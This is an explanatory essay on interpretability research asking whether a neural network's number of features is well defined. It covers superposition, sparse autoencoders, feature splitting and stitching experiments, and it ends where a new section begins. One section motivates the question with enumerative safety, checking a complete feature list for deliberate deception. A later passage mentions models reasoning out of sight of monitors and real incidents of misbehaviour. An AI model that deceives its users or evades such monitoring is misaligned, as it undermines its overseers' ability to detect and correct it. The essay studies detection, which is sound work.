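# Is the number of features in a neural network well defined?

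## What is a feature, and why would anyone count them?

A feature of a neural network is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a sentence being in French or a photograph showing a dog's snout. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, try to describe a network's internal activity as a combination of features. Between 2023 and 2024, the lists of candidate features found by their automatic tools grew from thousands of entries to tens of millions. It is an open question whether a network has a definite total for these lists to approach, as a species has a definite number of chromosomes.

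### Neurons and directions

A neural network processes an input in a series of steps called layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, the activation vector, which later layers take as input. A language model computes one activation vector per layer for every token (a word or a piece of a word). If the list has 512 entries, the layer has 512 dimensions, and each activation vector is a point in a 512-dimensional space. In some layers, each entry is the output of a single unit called a neuron. The easiest way to count features would be to count neurons.

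That would work if every neuron stood for one thing. Some do, such as the neurons in image networks that detect curves and little else. But *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in the image network Inception v1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such cases persuaded much of the field to look for another unit, though *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) and *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) have since argued that neurons are easier to read than these cases suggest.

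The other unit is a direction. A direction in activation space is a fixed pattern across all the neurons of a layer, so much of this one, a little less of that one. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has its own direction, and an activation vector is the sum of those directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present:

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

Here h is the activation vector, w₁ is the direction of feature 1 and x₁ is its strength on the input in question. The standard example comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that stand for single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". A feature may still be a very complicated function of the text, because only the last step, from the strengths to the vector, has to be simple addition. The hypothesis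 doesn't specify how many terms the sum has. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) add in *Toy Models of Superposition* that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be, which matters a good deal for counting them.

### More features than dimensions

A 512-dimensional space has room for at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, so if features needed right angles, a layer could hold no more features than it has dimensions. Superposition means storing more features than that by letting their directions overlap, and the superposition hypothesis is that networks do this. It is possible because high-dimensional spaces have room for a great many directions that are almost perpendicular. The overlap causes interference, which means that anything that reads one feature also picks up a little of its neighbours.

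Overlap does little harm when features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, because two overlapping features then rarely occur together. Language seems to have many sparse features. Elhage and colleagues observe that language models hold information about people who are not widely known, including several of the paper's authors, whose names presumably make up far less than one token in a million.

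They also demonstrated superposition by training tiny networks to squeeze five artificial features into two numbers and then recover all five. When the features were present on most inputs, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When the features became rare, it stored more of them, at overlapping angles. So the number of features in the same two-dimensional layer went up because the data changed. The researchers could say how many there were because they had made the data themselves, but nobody has a list of the features to check against for a real language model.

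A small case can be worked by hand. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, place three directions of length 1 in a plane, 120° apart:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−½, √3/2)
- C = (−½, −√3/2)

If only feature A is present, with strength 1, the activation vector is (1, 0). To read the features back, we project this vector onto each feature's direction, which gives 1 for A, −½ for B and −½ for C. We then apply ReLU, a standard operation in neural networks that replaces negative numbers with zero. The readings become 1, 0 and 0, which match the original strengths. The same method works for B alone or C alone, at any strength, so two dimensions can hold three features without error as long as only one is present at a time.

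If all three are present equally, the directions add up to zero, and no method of reading can distinguish the result from the vector for an input with no features at all. If only A and B are present, the vector is (½, √3/2), which is the exact opposite of C, and the readings for A and B are at half strength. Someone who saw many activation vectors at that point might well record a fourth feature, with a direction opposite to C, instead of the pair. The geometry alone does not determine whether this plane holds three features or four.

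The number of features that can be read from a layer also depends on how accurately they must be read and by what means. Shi and colleagues consider a layer with a single dimension, whose value is feature 1 minus feature 2. Each feature is either on or off, and rarely on. A positive value means feature 1 is on, and a negative value means feature 2 is on. A decoder that treats the two signs separately recovers both features almost perfectly, and it does better the rarer they are. The best linear decoder never accounts for more than half of the variation in either feature. If we require more accuracy than that, the layer has two readable features or none, depending on the type of decoder allowed. Shi and colleagues therefore insist that feature counts can be compared only after fixing the distribution of the features, the accuracy required and the family of decoders.

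### The sparse autoencoder

The standard tool for finding feature directions in a trained network is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network that researchers train on activation vectors from the first. Its units are called latents. Each latent is a candidate feature, and the full set is called a dictionary.

The SAE works in two steps. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes one number for each latent:

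fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The weights eᵢ and the offset bᵢ are learned. If the sum in the brackets is negative, ReLU turns it into zero and the latent is inactive on that input. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from the latents that are left:

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_N d_N

Each dᵢ is the learned direction of one latent, c is a constant vector, and N is the dictionary size. Apart from the constant, this is the same sum as in the linear representation hypothesis, with latents in place of features.

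Training adjusts all of these numbers, little by little, to lower a quantity called the loss. With every direction held to length 1, the loss on one vector is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N)

The term on the left is the squared reconstruction error, which is small when the rebuilt vector is close to the original. The term on the right is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the latents. Without the penalty, a dictionary with two latents per neuron could copy the layer, using one latent for each neuron's positive values and another for its negative values. It would rebuild every vector perfectly but explain nothing. The researcher chooses λ, which sets how much accuracy to trade for fewer active latents. The average number of latents active on one input is the L0. In the OpenAI paper *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025)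 drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents on each input, which sets the L0 directly.

Researchers don't specify in advance which concepts the SAE should find. After training it, they look at the inputs that activate a latent most strongly and try to name it, sometimes with striking success. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a latent in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it, although they had trained the SAE only on text.

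Researchers choose the dictionary size N before training starts, and training cannot raise it, so N is not a finding like these. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents for a single layer of 512 neurons, then did most of their detailed work on one with 4,096. Templeton and colleagues trained three for one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents. These sizes are all powers of two, which engineers choose for convenience and would be unlikely to find by counting.

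The loss does not identify a correct dictionary size either. Templeton and colleagues found that the size with the lowest loss for a given amount of computing grew as that amount increased, so a laboratory with more computing would have arrived at a larger number for the same model. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which an infinitely large dictionary with one active latent per input could place a latent at every possible activation vector. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly and be as sparse as possible, but it would capture no structure.

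### Latents, live latents and features

Reports of large dictionaries make it easy to confuse three quantities: the number of latents in the dictionary, the number of latents that ever activate, and the number of features in the network. Templeton and colleagues, like many others, call latents "features", so readers can easily mistake "34 million features", the size of a dictionary, for a discovery about Claude.

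During training, many latents in a large dictionary stop activating on any input, and researchers call these latents dead. Both teams in the table below count a latent as dead if it stays inactive over 10 million tokens.

| Network | Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Latents that activate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.05 million | about 2% | about 1.03 million | Templeton and colleagues |
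| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4.2 million | about 35% | about 2.7 million | Templeton and colleagues |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | about 65% | about 12 million | Templeton and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | about 15 million | Gao and colleagues |

The number of live latents also depends on researchers' choices, although it looks more like a measurement than the dictionary size does because nobody sets it directly. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died when they took no precautions. They reduced this to 7% in their largest dictionary by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. The count also depends on the length of the sample, because a latent for something that occurs once in 50 million tokens will probably look dead over 10 million. The three dictionaries for Claude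 3 Sonnet had from one million to 12 million live latents, even though all three were trained on the same layer and had fewer than 300 latents active on an average token.

Researchers want to know how many features the network has, and neither of the other two figures estimates that number. A dictionary can undercount features because it lacks a latent for something the network represents. It can also overcount them, since one latent in a small dictionary often splits into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary ("feature splitting"). Some latents may correspond to nothing the network has learned. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, collect cases in which standard methods, including SAEs, give plausible-looking explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions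 had hardly moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

Features could still be real. Bricken and colleagues stayed agnostic on whether networks are fundamentally made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though they saw the recurrence of similar latents across different models as a sign of something real. But real things, such as clouds, can lack a definite number.

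### Why a complete list would matter

The strongest practical reason to care about the total is AI safety. Elhage and colleagues wanted to be confident that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive its users. Behavioural tests cannot provide that confidence, because testers can try only some of the possible inputs. They proposed listing every feature in the model and checking the whole list, an approach often called enumerative safety. They hoped this would also catch dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

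A single example is enough to show that some feature is involved in deception, but showing that no feature is involved requires a complete list. A list that covers 99% of the features is not enough, because the missing 1% could include one involved in deception.

Elhage and colleagues recognised that researchers should not try to show that "there is no deception feature", because a model that represents the world will also represent deceit, which it must do to follow the plot of a spy novel. They suggested showing, roughly, that no feature for deceptive behaviour takes part in the circuits, or chains of computation, that lead to certain actions. This claim still requires a complete list of features, because it covers every feature for deceptive behaviour.

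The safety argument needs a complete list of features, but the list need not be unique. If two lists of different lengths both covered everything, a safety team could check either, and an ambiguous total would do no harm. But it is hard to define "covered everything" without a total to compare against. Reconstruction error is the obvious measure, and by that measure the dictionaries of 2024 fell short. Those for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activation vectors. When Gao and colleagues ran GPT-4 on the reconstructions from their 16 million latents, its performance fell to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute. Even low error would not be enough, because the useless infinite dictionary has no error at all. The completeness that the safety argument requires depends on having the right units, so the argument still faces the problem of how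 to count features.

Interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have meanwhile adopted more modest goals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, once described the aim as a kind of MRI scan that would fully reveal the inner workings of a model. In December 2025 Nanda, Smith and colleagues, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, wrote that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had historically focused on understanding networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, and that it now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Among the reasons are that newer models do more of their reasoning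 without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor from outside, and that several real incidents of misbehaviour needed investigating. A monitor that catches one kind of misconduct is useful without a complete list of features, but anyone who still hopes to use features to guarantee that a model contains nothing dangerous has to ask how many there are in total.

### When a count is well defined

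A count is well defined if it stays the same under choices that should not matter, or if whoever reports it specifies the choices it depends on. The dimension of a space meets the first, stricter condition, because the number of axes is the same however one chooses them. The population of a city depends on the boundary and the date, so it meets only the looser condition, and it has a definite value once a census office has specified both.

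If the number of features is a property of the network, it should not depend on the settings of the method used to find them, such as the dictionary size, the sparsity penalty, and the random seed. It can depend on the network and the layer, because those define what is being studied, and nobody would expect two layers to have the same number. Whether it should depend on the data is less clear. One could reasonably want to count the features a model uses on English prose, or those it would use on any input, and these counts may be very different.

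It is easy to make a count well defined by stating and fixing the choices behind it, but how informative the count is varies. The figure of 33,554,432 latents is definite but describes only the SAE. Gao and colleagues fixed the number of active latents (L0) at 32 and compared models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family. The larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error. Dictionary size at a stated error and L0 therefore seems to track something about the networks, though it is not a count of their features.

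The stricter kind of count may also be impossible, however careful the method. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would determine a single value for it, and Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers have paid too little attention to whether the quantities they study are identifiable. If two dictionaries of different sizes described a network's activation vectors equally well on every possible input, we could not use more data to choose between them. We would need some further principle, and the number of features would depend on that principle.

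## Do the definitions of a feature allow features to be counted?

A definition of "feature" could supply that further principle if we could use it to tell whether we have one feature or two. The logician Gottlob Frege pointed out that a pile of cards can be counted as one pack or as 52 cards, so it has no number until someone says what to count. Interpretability researchers have not agreed on what to count as a feature. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things they call features (single neurons, directions, the latents of an SAE and the components of a circuit) and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

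In 2022, Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature that give very different counts. They preferred one but thought it important not to settle on a definition too early.

### Any function of the input

On the most permissive definition, a feature is any function of the input. Suppose an input can be in French or not, can be a question or not, and can mention a dog or not. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of input. A yes-or-no function assigns an answer to each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such functions. "In French" and "either in French or a question that mentions a dog" are two of them. Anyone who can read the three properties from an activation vector can work out all 256. With four properties there are 65,536 functions, and with five there are more than four billion.

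Elhage and colleagues rejected this definition because "cat" and "car" seem to be features, while "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" seem to be mixtures of features. The definition doesn't distinguish features from mixtures, because it counts every function as a feature.

We could try to repair the definition by counting only the functions that a simple decoder can read. Suppose the layer gives each of the three properties its own direction, at right angles to the others, and the decoder can only compute a weighted sum and compare it with a threshold. Then 104 of the 256 functions remain. They include "in French and a question" but not "in French or a question, but not both". They also include "has at least two of the three properties", which few people would call a feature. A slightly more powerful decoder would add some of the excluded functions back to the count.

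If there is no limit on the decoder, the feature count does not describe the network. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) points out that if each input has its own activation vector at every layer, a powerful enough decoder can extract the same properties from every layer. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) argues that language models are in practice invertible over a restricted set of inputs, meaning that one can find a function that recovers the input. If so, every layer has as many features as there are functions of the text, regardless of what the network has learned.

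### A property that people can interpret

Requiring that people understand a feature removes most of the 256 functions. Elhage and colleagues hesitated over this definition too, because a network may discover something that we do not understand. Their example was AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting how proteins fold, which might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has yet recognised. Under this definition, the structure would become a feature once a chemist recognised it, so the number of features would increase without any change to the network.

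Familiar concepts are also hard to count. Lewis Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, asks whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of breeds, and whether "dog" and "greyhound" are both simple. People understand both words, so the requirement doesn't tell us whether to count one, the other or both.

Whether a feature is found can also depend on the observer's vocabulary. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on a small network trained on the moves of Othello, a board game played with black and white discs. Researchers trained linear decoders to read the state of the board from the activation vectors. Decoders trained to identify black and white discs were right only 62–75% of the time, while those trained to identify "my disc" and "your disc" reached 99%. Both descriptions are easy to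 understand, and anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one into the other. But a researcher who required 90% accuracy and tested only for colours would have concluded that the network had no linear features for the board.

Some parts of a computation may have no everyday description. Smith's example is a counter that records how many times a program has repeated a step. It has a simple, discrete job, but it corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output, so someone who looked only at those would struggle to interpret it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, keeps the requirement that a feature match a concept people can interpret, and adds that changing the feature should change the model's behaviour. This excludes properties that the network ignores, but the count still depends on who is looking.

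### A property that a larger network would give its own neuron

For most of their paper, Elhage and colleagues had a less obvious definition in mind: a feature is a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. The idea is that a network in superposition is a compressed version of a larger one. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, likewise describe how such a network could be treated as a compressed form of a hypothetical larger network in which each neuron represents a single concept. If we had the larger network, we could count the features by counting its neurons.

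If a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would dedicate a neuron to, we can't count features until we specify the larger network and its training data. The definition also gives a final list of features only if the list stops changing beyond some network size. Suppose that a network has a neuron for dogs, and that one ten times larger has neurons for individual breeds instead. Moving to the larger network would then remove "dog" from the list and add "greyhound". If larger networks keep making finer distinctions, the list may never stop changing.

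Elhage and colleagues admit that their definition is "slightly circular". We can see this in the idea of dedicating a neuron to a property. Every neuron responds to something, and we could call whatever it responds to one property. To say that a neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars isn't dedicated to one property, we already need to know that these are two properties.

The definition has another problem even if its circularity is harmless. It specifies the features of the *input*, which would be the same for a tiny network and an enormous one trained on similar data. To count the tiny network's features, we still have to decide which of these it represents.

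### What it takes to represent a property

Researchers use "represents" for claims of very different strength. Shi and colleagues separate six levels.

| Level | What the claim says |
|---|---|
| 1. Encoded | Some decoder predicts the property better than a guess that ignores the activation vector |
| 2. Accessible | A decoder of a stated type recovers the property's value to a stated accuracy |
| 3. Identified | Samples of activation vectors are enough to recover the feature's direction |
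| 4. Substitutable | The network behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces the activation vector |
| 5. Causally used | Changing the feature changes behaviour by the claimed route |
| 6. Faithful to the mechanism | An explanation in terms of features predicts the results of interventions that nobody used to construct it |

A property can be encoded without being accessible. For the two features that Shi and colleagues store in a single dimension, linear decoders do better than guessing but fall far short of 90% accuracy. A researcher who required 90% accuracy from a linear decoder would count two encoded features and no accessible ones. The choice of test inputs can also affect the count. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which concerns models that control robots, calls a property weakly decodable if a decoder works on inputs like those it was trained on, and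 strongly decodable if the same decoder still works after researchers alter the inputs. Some properties may be only weakly decodable.

Features can also be accessible without being identified. For example, a layer might have two features at right angles whose strengths independently follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Anyone who knows the two directions can read both features exactly. But the activation vectors form a round cloud, so no sample, however large, is enough to work out the directions or even the number of features. Three independent, normally distributed features with directions 120° apart, each with mean 0 and variance 2/3, would produce exactly the same cloud. Sparse features are easier to find because they stretch the cloud along their own directions, which is why dictionary methods may be able to recover them. However, Shi and colleagues cite an analysis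 in which SAEs recover the true features only under stringent conditions on sparsity.

Substitution tests a whole dictionary, and dictionaries of different sizes may pass. Shi and colleagues describe a case in which an SAE trained to reconstruct activation vectors used 593 latents for a cluster around a single direction, while an SAE trained mainly to preserve the network's output used two. Replacing the values along that direction with values from other inputs, on every token after the first, barely changed the output. A count based on reconstruction would therefore include hundreds of latents that a count based on behaviour could leave out. Preserving the output does not guarantee a faithful explanation, however. SAEs trained only to match the output learned different latents from different random starts, and the computation took different routes through the network.

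The gap between accessible and used information is probably the most important one for counting features, because decoding is easy and networks make a lot of information available by accident. Shi and colleagues cite a proof that, if a layer is wide enough and has suitable random weights, a linear decoder can read a new feature, "both are present", for every pair of input features. With 1,000 input features, there are 499,500 of these new features, and training has produced none of them. A decoder may also compute something that the network never does. *Representation in large language models* (2025) notes that a decoder more complex than the network can learn a function that the network could not, which is one reason researchers prefer small linear decoders.

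Requiring causal use excludes these accidents but introduces another threshold. Some language models have single neurons that detect French text. Shi and colleagues report that silencing one such neuron raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. Whether the larger model "uses" its French neuron depends on how small an effect counts as use.

The counts also do not have to shrink from one level to the next. A later layer can use a feature without recovering its value accurately, so a causally used feature may still fail the test for accessibility. Shi and colleagues therefore treat the levels as different kinds of evidence and warn against reading them as a strict chain.

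Lee and colleagues propose making such claims precise by specifying the model, layer, property, data and permitted error, and by stating whether the claim is that the network forms a representation or uses one. This works well for a property that someone has already named. Given a list of 1,000 properties, we could test each one and report how many passed, and another laboratory could check the result. But counting all the features in the network would require a list of every property worth testing, which the proposal does not provide. Lee and colleagues worry that researchers face an endless series of tests for ever finer features.

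Before counting, we would also need a rule for deciding which features on the list are duplicates. One study of "gender" looks at pairs of nouns such as "king" and "queen", while another looks at bias in sentences about nurses. Lee and colleagues warn that features with the same name may differ in this way, so the two studies may have found one feature or two. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

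### The strong and weak feature hypotheses

All these definitions assume that what a network represents comes in separate items. Smith, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, doubts that this holds for everything a network does. On the weak reading of the linear representation hypothesis, some or many of the features a network uses have their own directions, while on the strong reading all or nearly all of them do. Smith thinks there is good evidence for the weak reading, including the successes of SAEs. The strong reading is much more speculative, because finding many meaningful directions doesn't show that the network uses nothing else.

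Smith separates both readings from monosemanticity, the further assumption that each direction stands for one thing that people can understand on its own. If the strong reading and monosemanticity are both true, a large enough catalogue of features completely describes the model, and its length is a fact about the whole model. The weak reading supports at best a lower bound, since we cannot tell from "some" how much the catalogue leaves out.

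The main argument against the strong reading comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system can represent a rule *tacitly*, meaning that it behaves as if it knew the rule although no part of it stands for the rule. A chess player may well have an explicit mental picture of the board, but choosing a move on the picture is about as hard as choosing one on the board. At some stage, a process must simply produce the move. Smith suggests that the chess program AlphaZero might choose one move over another because a search 200 moves deep favoured it. We may then be unable to find the reason anywhere in the system, in which case there would be no feature to count.

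This affects one attempt to estimate the total number of features. Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), observed that the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, while the model's knowledge also covered small coffee shops and street intersections. There must be at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood. Olah inferred that there were at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary had found, which would put the total above a billion. Smith objects that this inference is valid only if the model has to store each fact as a separate direction. If some of its knowledge is tacit, we can't infer the number of features from the number of facts.

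I would not say that this refutes the estimate.

The chess example shows that tacit knowledge is possible, but it is limited evidence about language models. AlphaZero's search is ordinary program code that calls a neural network, and Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model's weights. Nobody knows how much of a language model's knowledge is tacit, and the estimate of a billion features depends on how much is.

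One reader of Smith's essay observed that existing methods can't distinguish a network that doesn't fit the strong reading from one that fits it but has features nobody can interpret. The difference matters for counting, because the second network would still have a total number of features. The same reader had found that many concepts responded poorly to attempts to strengthen them by adding a vector, and took this as weak evidence against the strong reading. Another reader defended directions by arguing that whenever a network makes a decision, the boundary between the two outcomes picks out one direction, perpendicular to it. Smith replied that the matter was ultimately empirical.

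A third reader wondered whether a mathematical measure of how hard a task is to learn could distinguish explicit from tacit representation. Smith doubted it, because the distinction concerns how a system does a task, and two systems could do the same task equally well, one by using an explicit rule and the other by searching. If so, two networks with identical behaviour could have different numbers of features, and no behavioural test would reveal either number.

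Later work has mostly found evidence against the strong reading. Csordás, Potts and colleagues, in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), found networks that store several concepts in the same space at different orders of magnitude, so any one direction carries information about several concepts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls a demanding version of the strong claim "almost certainly false" for the usual type of language model, but accepts that directions approximate some features well. These counterexamples don't refute the weak reading, but Lee and colleagues object that it is too hard to refute, because its defenders can always say that an exception is not one of the "some" features it covers.

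The onion is a problem for counting directions, but not necessarily for counting features. Its layers share directions, but they store separate concepts that we could still count. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the state inside the system, from its content, what that state is about. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) reports an argument that talk of features confuses the two. Tacit knowledge is a more serious problem for counting features because it may have no separate vehicle of any kind.

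Smith also wrote that if the strong reading were true, a wide enough or well enough tuned SAE should converge on the set of real features, perhaps with a sudden change in its performance curves as researchers varied the settings. In 2024 Smith knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models.

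## Does the count level off as dictionaries grow?

Researchers have looked for a size beyond which larger dictionaries contain no new features. They compare the latents in dictionaries of different sizes and measure how much the reconstruction error falls each time the dictionary grows.

### One latent becomes three

Base64 encodes any data, such as an image in an email, as letters, digits and a few symbols. In the small language model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a dictionary of 512 latents had one latent for base64 text. A dictionary of 4,096 had three, and a dictionary of 16,384 had many more. This was the first reported case of feature splitting.

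Of the three latents, one responds mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The researchers could not interpret the third until they decoded the strings that activated it most strongly and found readable text. The split between letters and digits also matches a difference in the model's predictions. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, joins neighbouring digits into a single token, so the token after a lone digit is unlikely to be another digit. The digit latent makes another digit less likely, while the letter latent does not. The 512-latent dictionary therefore missed a distinction that the model makes.

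Other splits look more like artefacts. Shi and colleagues report one in GPT-2 Small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. The order in which two names appear in a sentence has only two possible values, but the SAE spread it over at least ten latents. Each latent was active on a small set of sentences. The sets hardly overlapped, and nobody could say what the sentences in a set had in common.

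Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is "some idealized set of features" that an unlimited dictionary would return. They suggested that these "true features" lie in tight clusters of similar directions, so a small dictionary covers each cluster with one or two broad latents, and a larger one splits these into narrower latents that separate the features. If so, the count would climb towards a true total as dictionaries grow. They thought finding this total would matter less than one might expect, because a small dictionary would still be a usable summary.

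The conjecture, quoted alone, makes them sound more committed to a true total than they were. Later in the paper, they consider continuous families of features, some of which can't be uniquely described by a finite number of directions, and suggest that this might be why splitting continued. They write that on some theories of this kind, the "correct number of features" may not be well-posed.

Bricken and colleagues' own data also don't fully fit the idea that larger dictionaries simply increase resolution. They traced latents for mathematical and scientific writing through three dictionaries and found that latents merged as well as split. If larger dictionaries only separated the members of clusters, each narrow latent would come from a single broad one.

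Splitting can also come to a natural end. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask found a single latent for days of the week in a GPT-2 dictionary of 768 latents, and latents for individual days in one of 49,152. There are only seven days to separate, but the larger dictionary also had latents for groups of several days, so the number of latents did not simply match the number of days.

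### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether a large enough SAE would find the true features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique (no other set would do as well), complete (it leaves nothing necessary out) and atomic (no member divides into smaller ones). If a network had a canonical set of units, its number of features would be the size of that set.

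They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, doubling the dictionary size each time from 768 to 98,304 latents. They also used two published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. To find out what a larger dictionary adds, they moved its latents into a smaller one, a method they call stitching.

The method starts by measuring the cosine similarity between the direction of each latent in the larger dictionary and every direction in the smaller one. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. If a latent's highest similarity is below a threshold, the researchers call it novel and add it to the smaller dictionary. If its highest similarity is above the threshold, they call it a reconstruction latent and use it to replace the latents it resembles, so that the dictionary doesn't represent the same information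 twice. Repeating these steps turns the smaller dictionary into the larger one.

The researchers chose the threshold by adding latents one at a time and measuring how each one changed the error. For GPT-2, latents with a best match below about 0.7 (an angle of roughly 45°) mostly lowered the error, and those above it mostly raised it. For Gemma, the threshold was about 0.4. A latent with a best match of 0.5 would therefore count as novel in GPT-2 but as a reconstruction latent in Gemma.

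Bussmann and Leask give the full breakdown for the step from 768 to 1,536 latents:

| Latents in the larger dictionary | Lowered the error when added | Raised the error when added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel (best match up to 0.7) | 628 | 29 | 657 |
| Reconstruction (best match above 0.7) | 281 | 598 | 879 |

One of the novel latents responds to the phrase "make sure". The most similar latents in the smaller dictionary, with a similarity of about 0.3, relate to suggesting, certainty and protection. On text that activates this latent, the smaller dictionary's error rises by 0.59, about twice as much as the larger one's. Adding all 657 novel latents to the smaller dictionary cut its overall error by almost 10%.

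This is good evidence that the smaller dictionary was incomplete and not just coarse. Chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain the result, because when Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same size, 94% of latents had a match above 0.7, compared with 57% here. The number of novel latents is less certain. Judged by direction, 657 latents are new, but judged by effect on the error, 909 latents (628 + 281) contribute something. Bussmann and Leask call their threshold "somewhat arbitrary".

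They also built an SAE they called Frankenstein's SAE. They started with the 768 latents of the smallest dictionary, then went through the larger dictionaries in order of size, adding every latent whose similarity to all those already collected was below 0.7. They wanted a better SAE, but the number of latents collected is also a count of distinct directions. The count was 1,425 after the 1,536-latent dictionary, 10,485 after the 12,288-latent one, and about 40,000 after the 49,152-latent one. It grew almost in proportion to the size of the largest dictionary included, with no sign of levelling off.

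The count of distinct directions can rise without the number of features rising. A narrow latent that splits off from a broad one counts as new if its direction has moved by more than 45°, and a 768-dimensional space has room for an enormous number of directions that far apart. But many latents reappear in larger dictionaries. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, found that about 70% of the latents in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had matches in every larger dictionary they trained, up to 131,072 latents.

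### Taking latents apart

Stitching also revealed latents in the larger dictionaries that each closely resembled several latents in a smaller one. These looked like composite latents, which represent a combination such as "blue square" where a smaller dictionary has separate latents for "blue" and "square". The sparsity penalty favors such combinations because it is lower when one latent is active than when two are.

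To look for composites systematically, Leask and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE" on the directions of another SAE's latents rather than on activation vectors. The meta-SAE had 2,304 "meta-latents" and used about four of them to rebuild each of the 49,152 directions in one GPT-2 dictionary.

The latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words beginning with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system decomposed into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities.

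To check that such lists were informative, the researchers had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, write descriptions of the latents and meta-latents. They then gave the model the descriptions of one latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent out of five. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. But the four wrong answers were random latents, so "scientists" and "Germany" would often be enough to pick out Einstein. The test therefore shows that the meta-latents are relevant to the latent, but not that they fully account for it.

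The meta-latents explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The remaining 45% may include something that distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. If the network has a separate component for that, "Einstein" might count as a feature alongside its parts. The decomposition of "Android" also includes Californian cities, which seem more like an association than a part of the concept. This suggests that some of these decompositions show what related latents share rather than what they consist of.

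The stronger evidence for composites is that the meta-latents resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest direction from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction became only slightly worse. This suggests the larger dictionary was combining much of what a small dictionary already contained. It doesn't show that there are 2,304 atomic features, because the researchers chose that number too, and a meta-SAE of another size might have divided the latents differently.

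The experiments are evidence against the idea that making SAEs larger will find canonical units. The small dictionaries were incomplete, and at least one large dictionary contained composites, so a dictionary might stop being atomic before it became complete. Its size would then not equal the number of atomic features.

Neither experiment rules out canonical units. In chemistry, even if every small collection of substances lacked some elements and every large one contained compounds, there would still be a definite number of elements. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and note that they studied only two language models and none of the very large dictionaries.

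### Splitting without end

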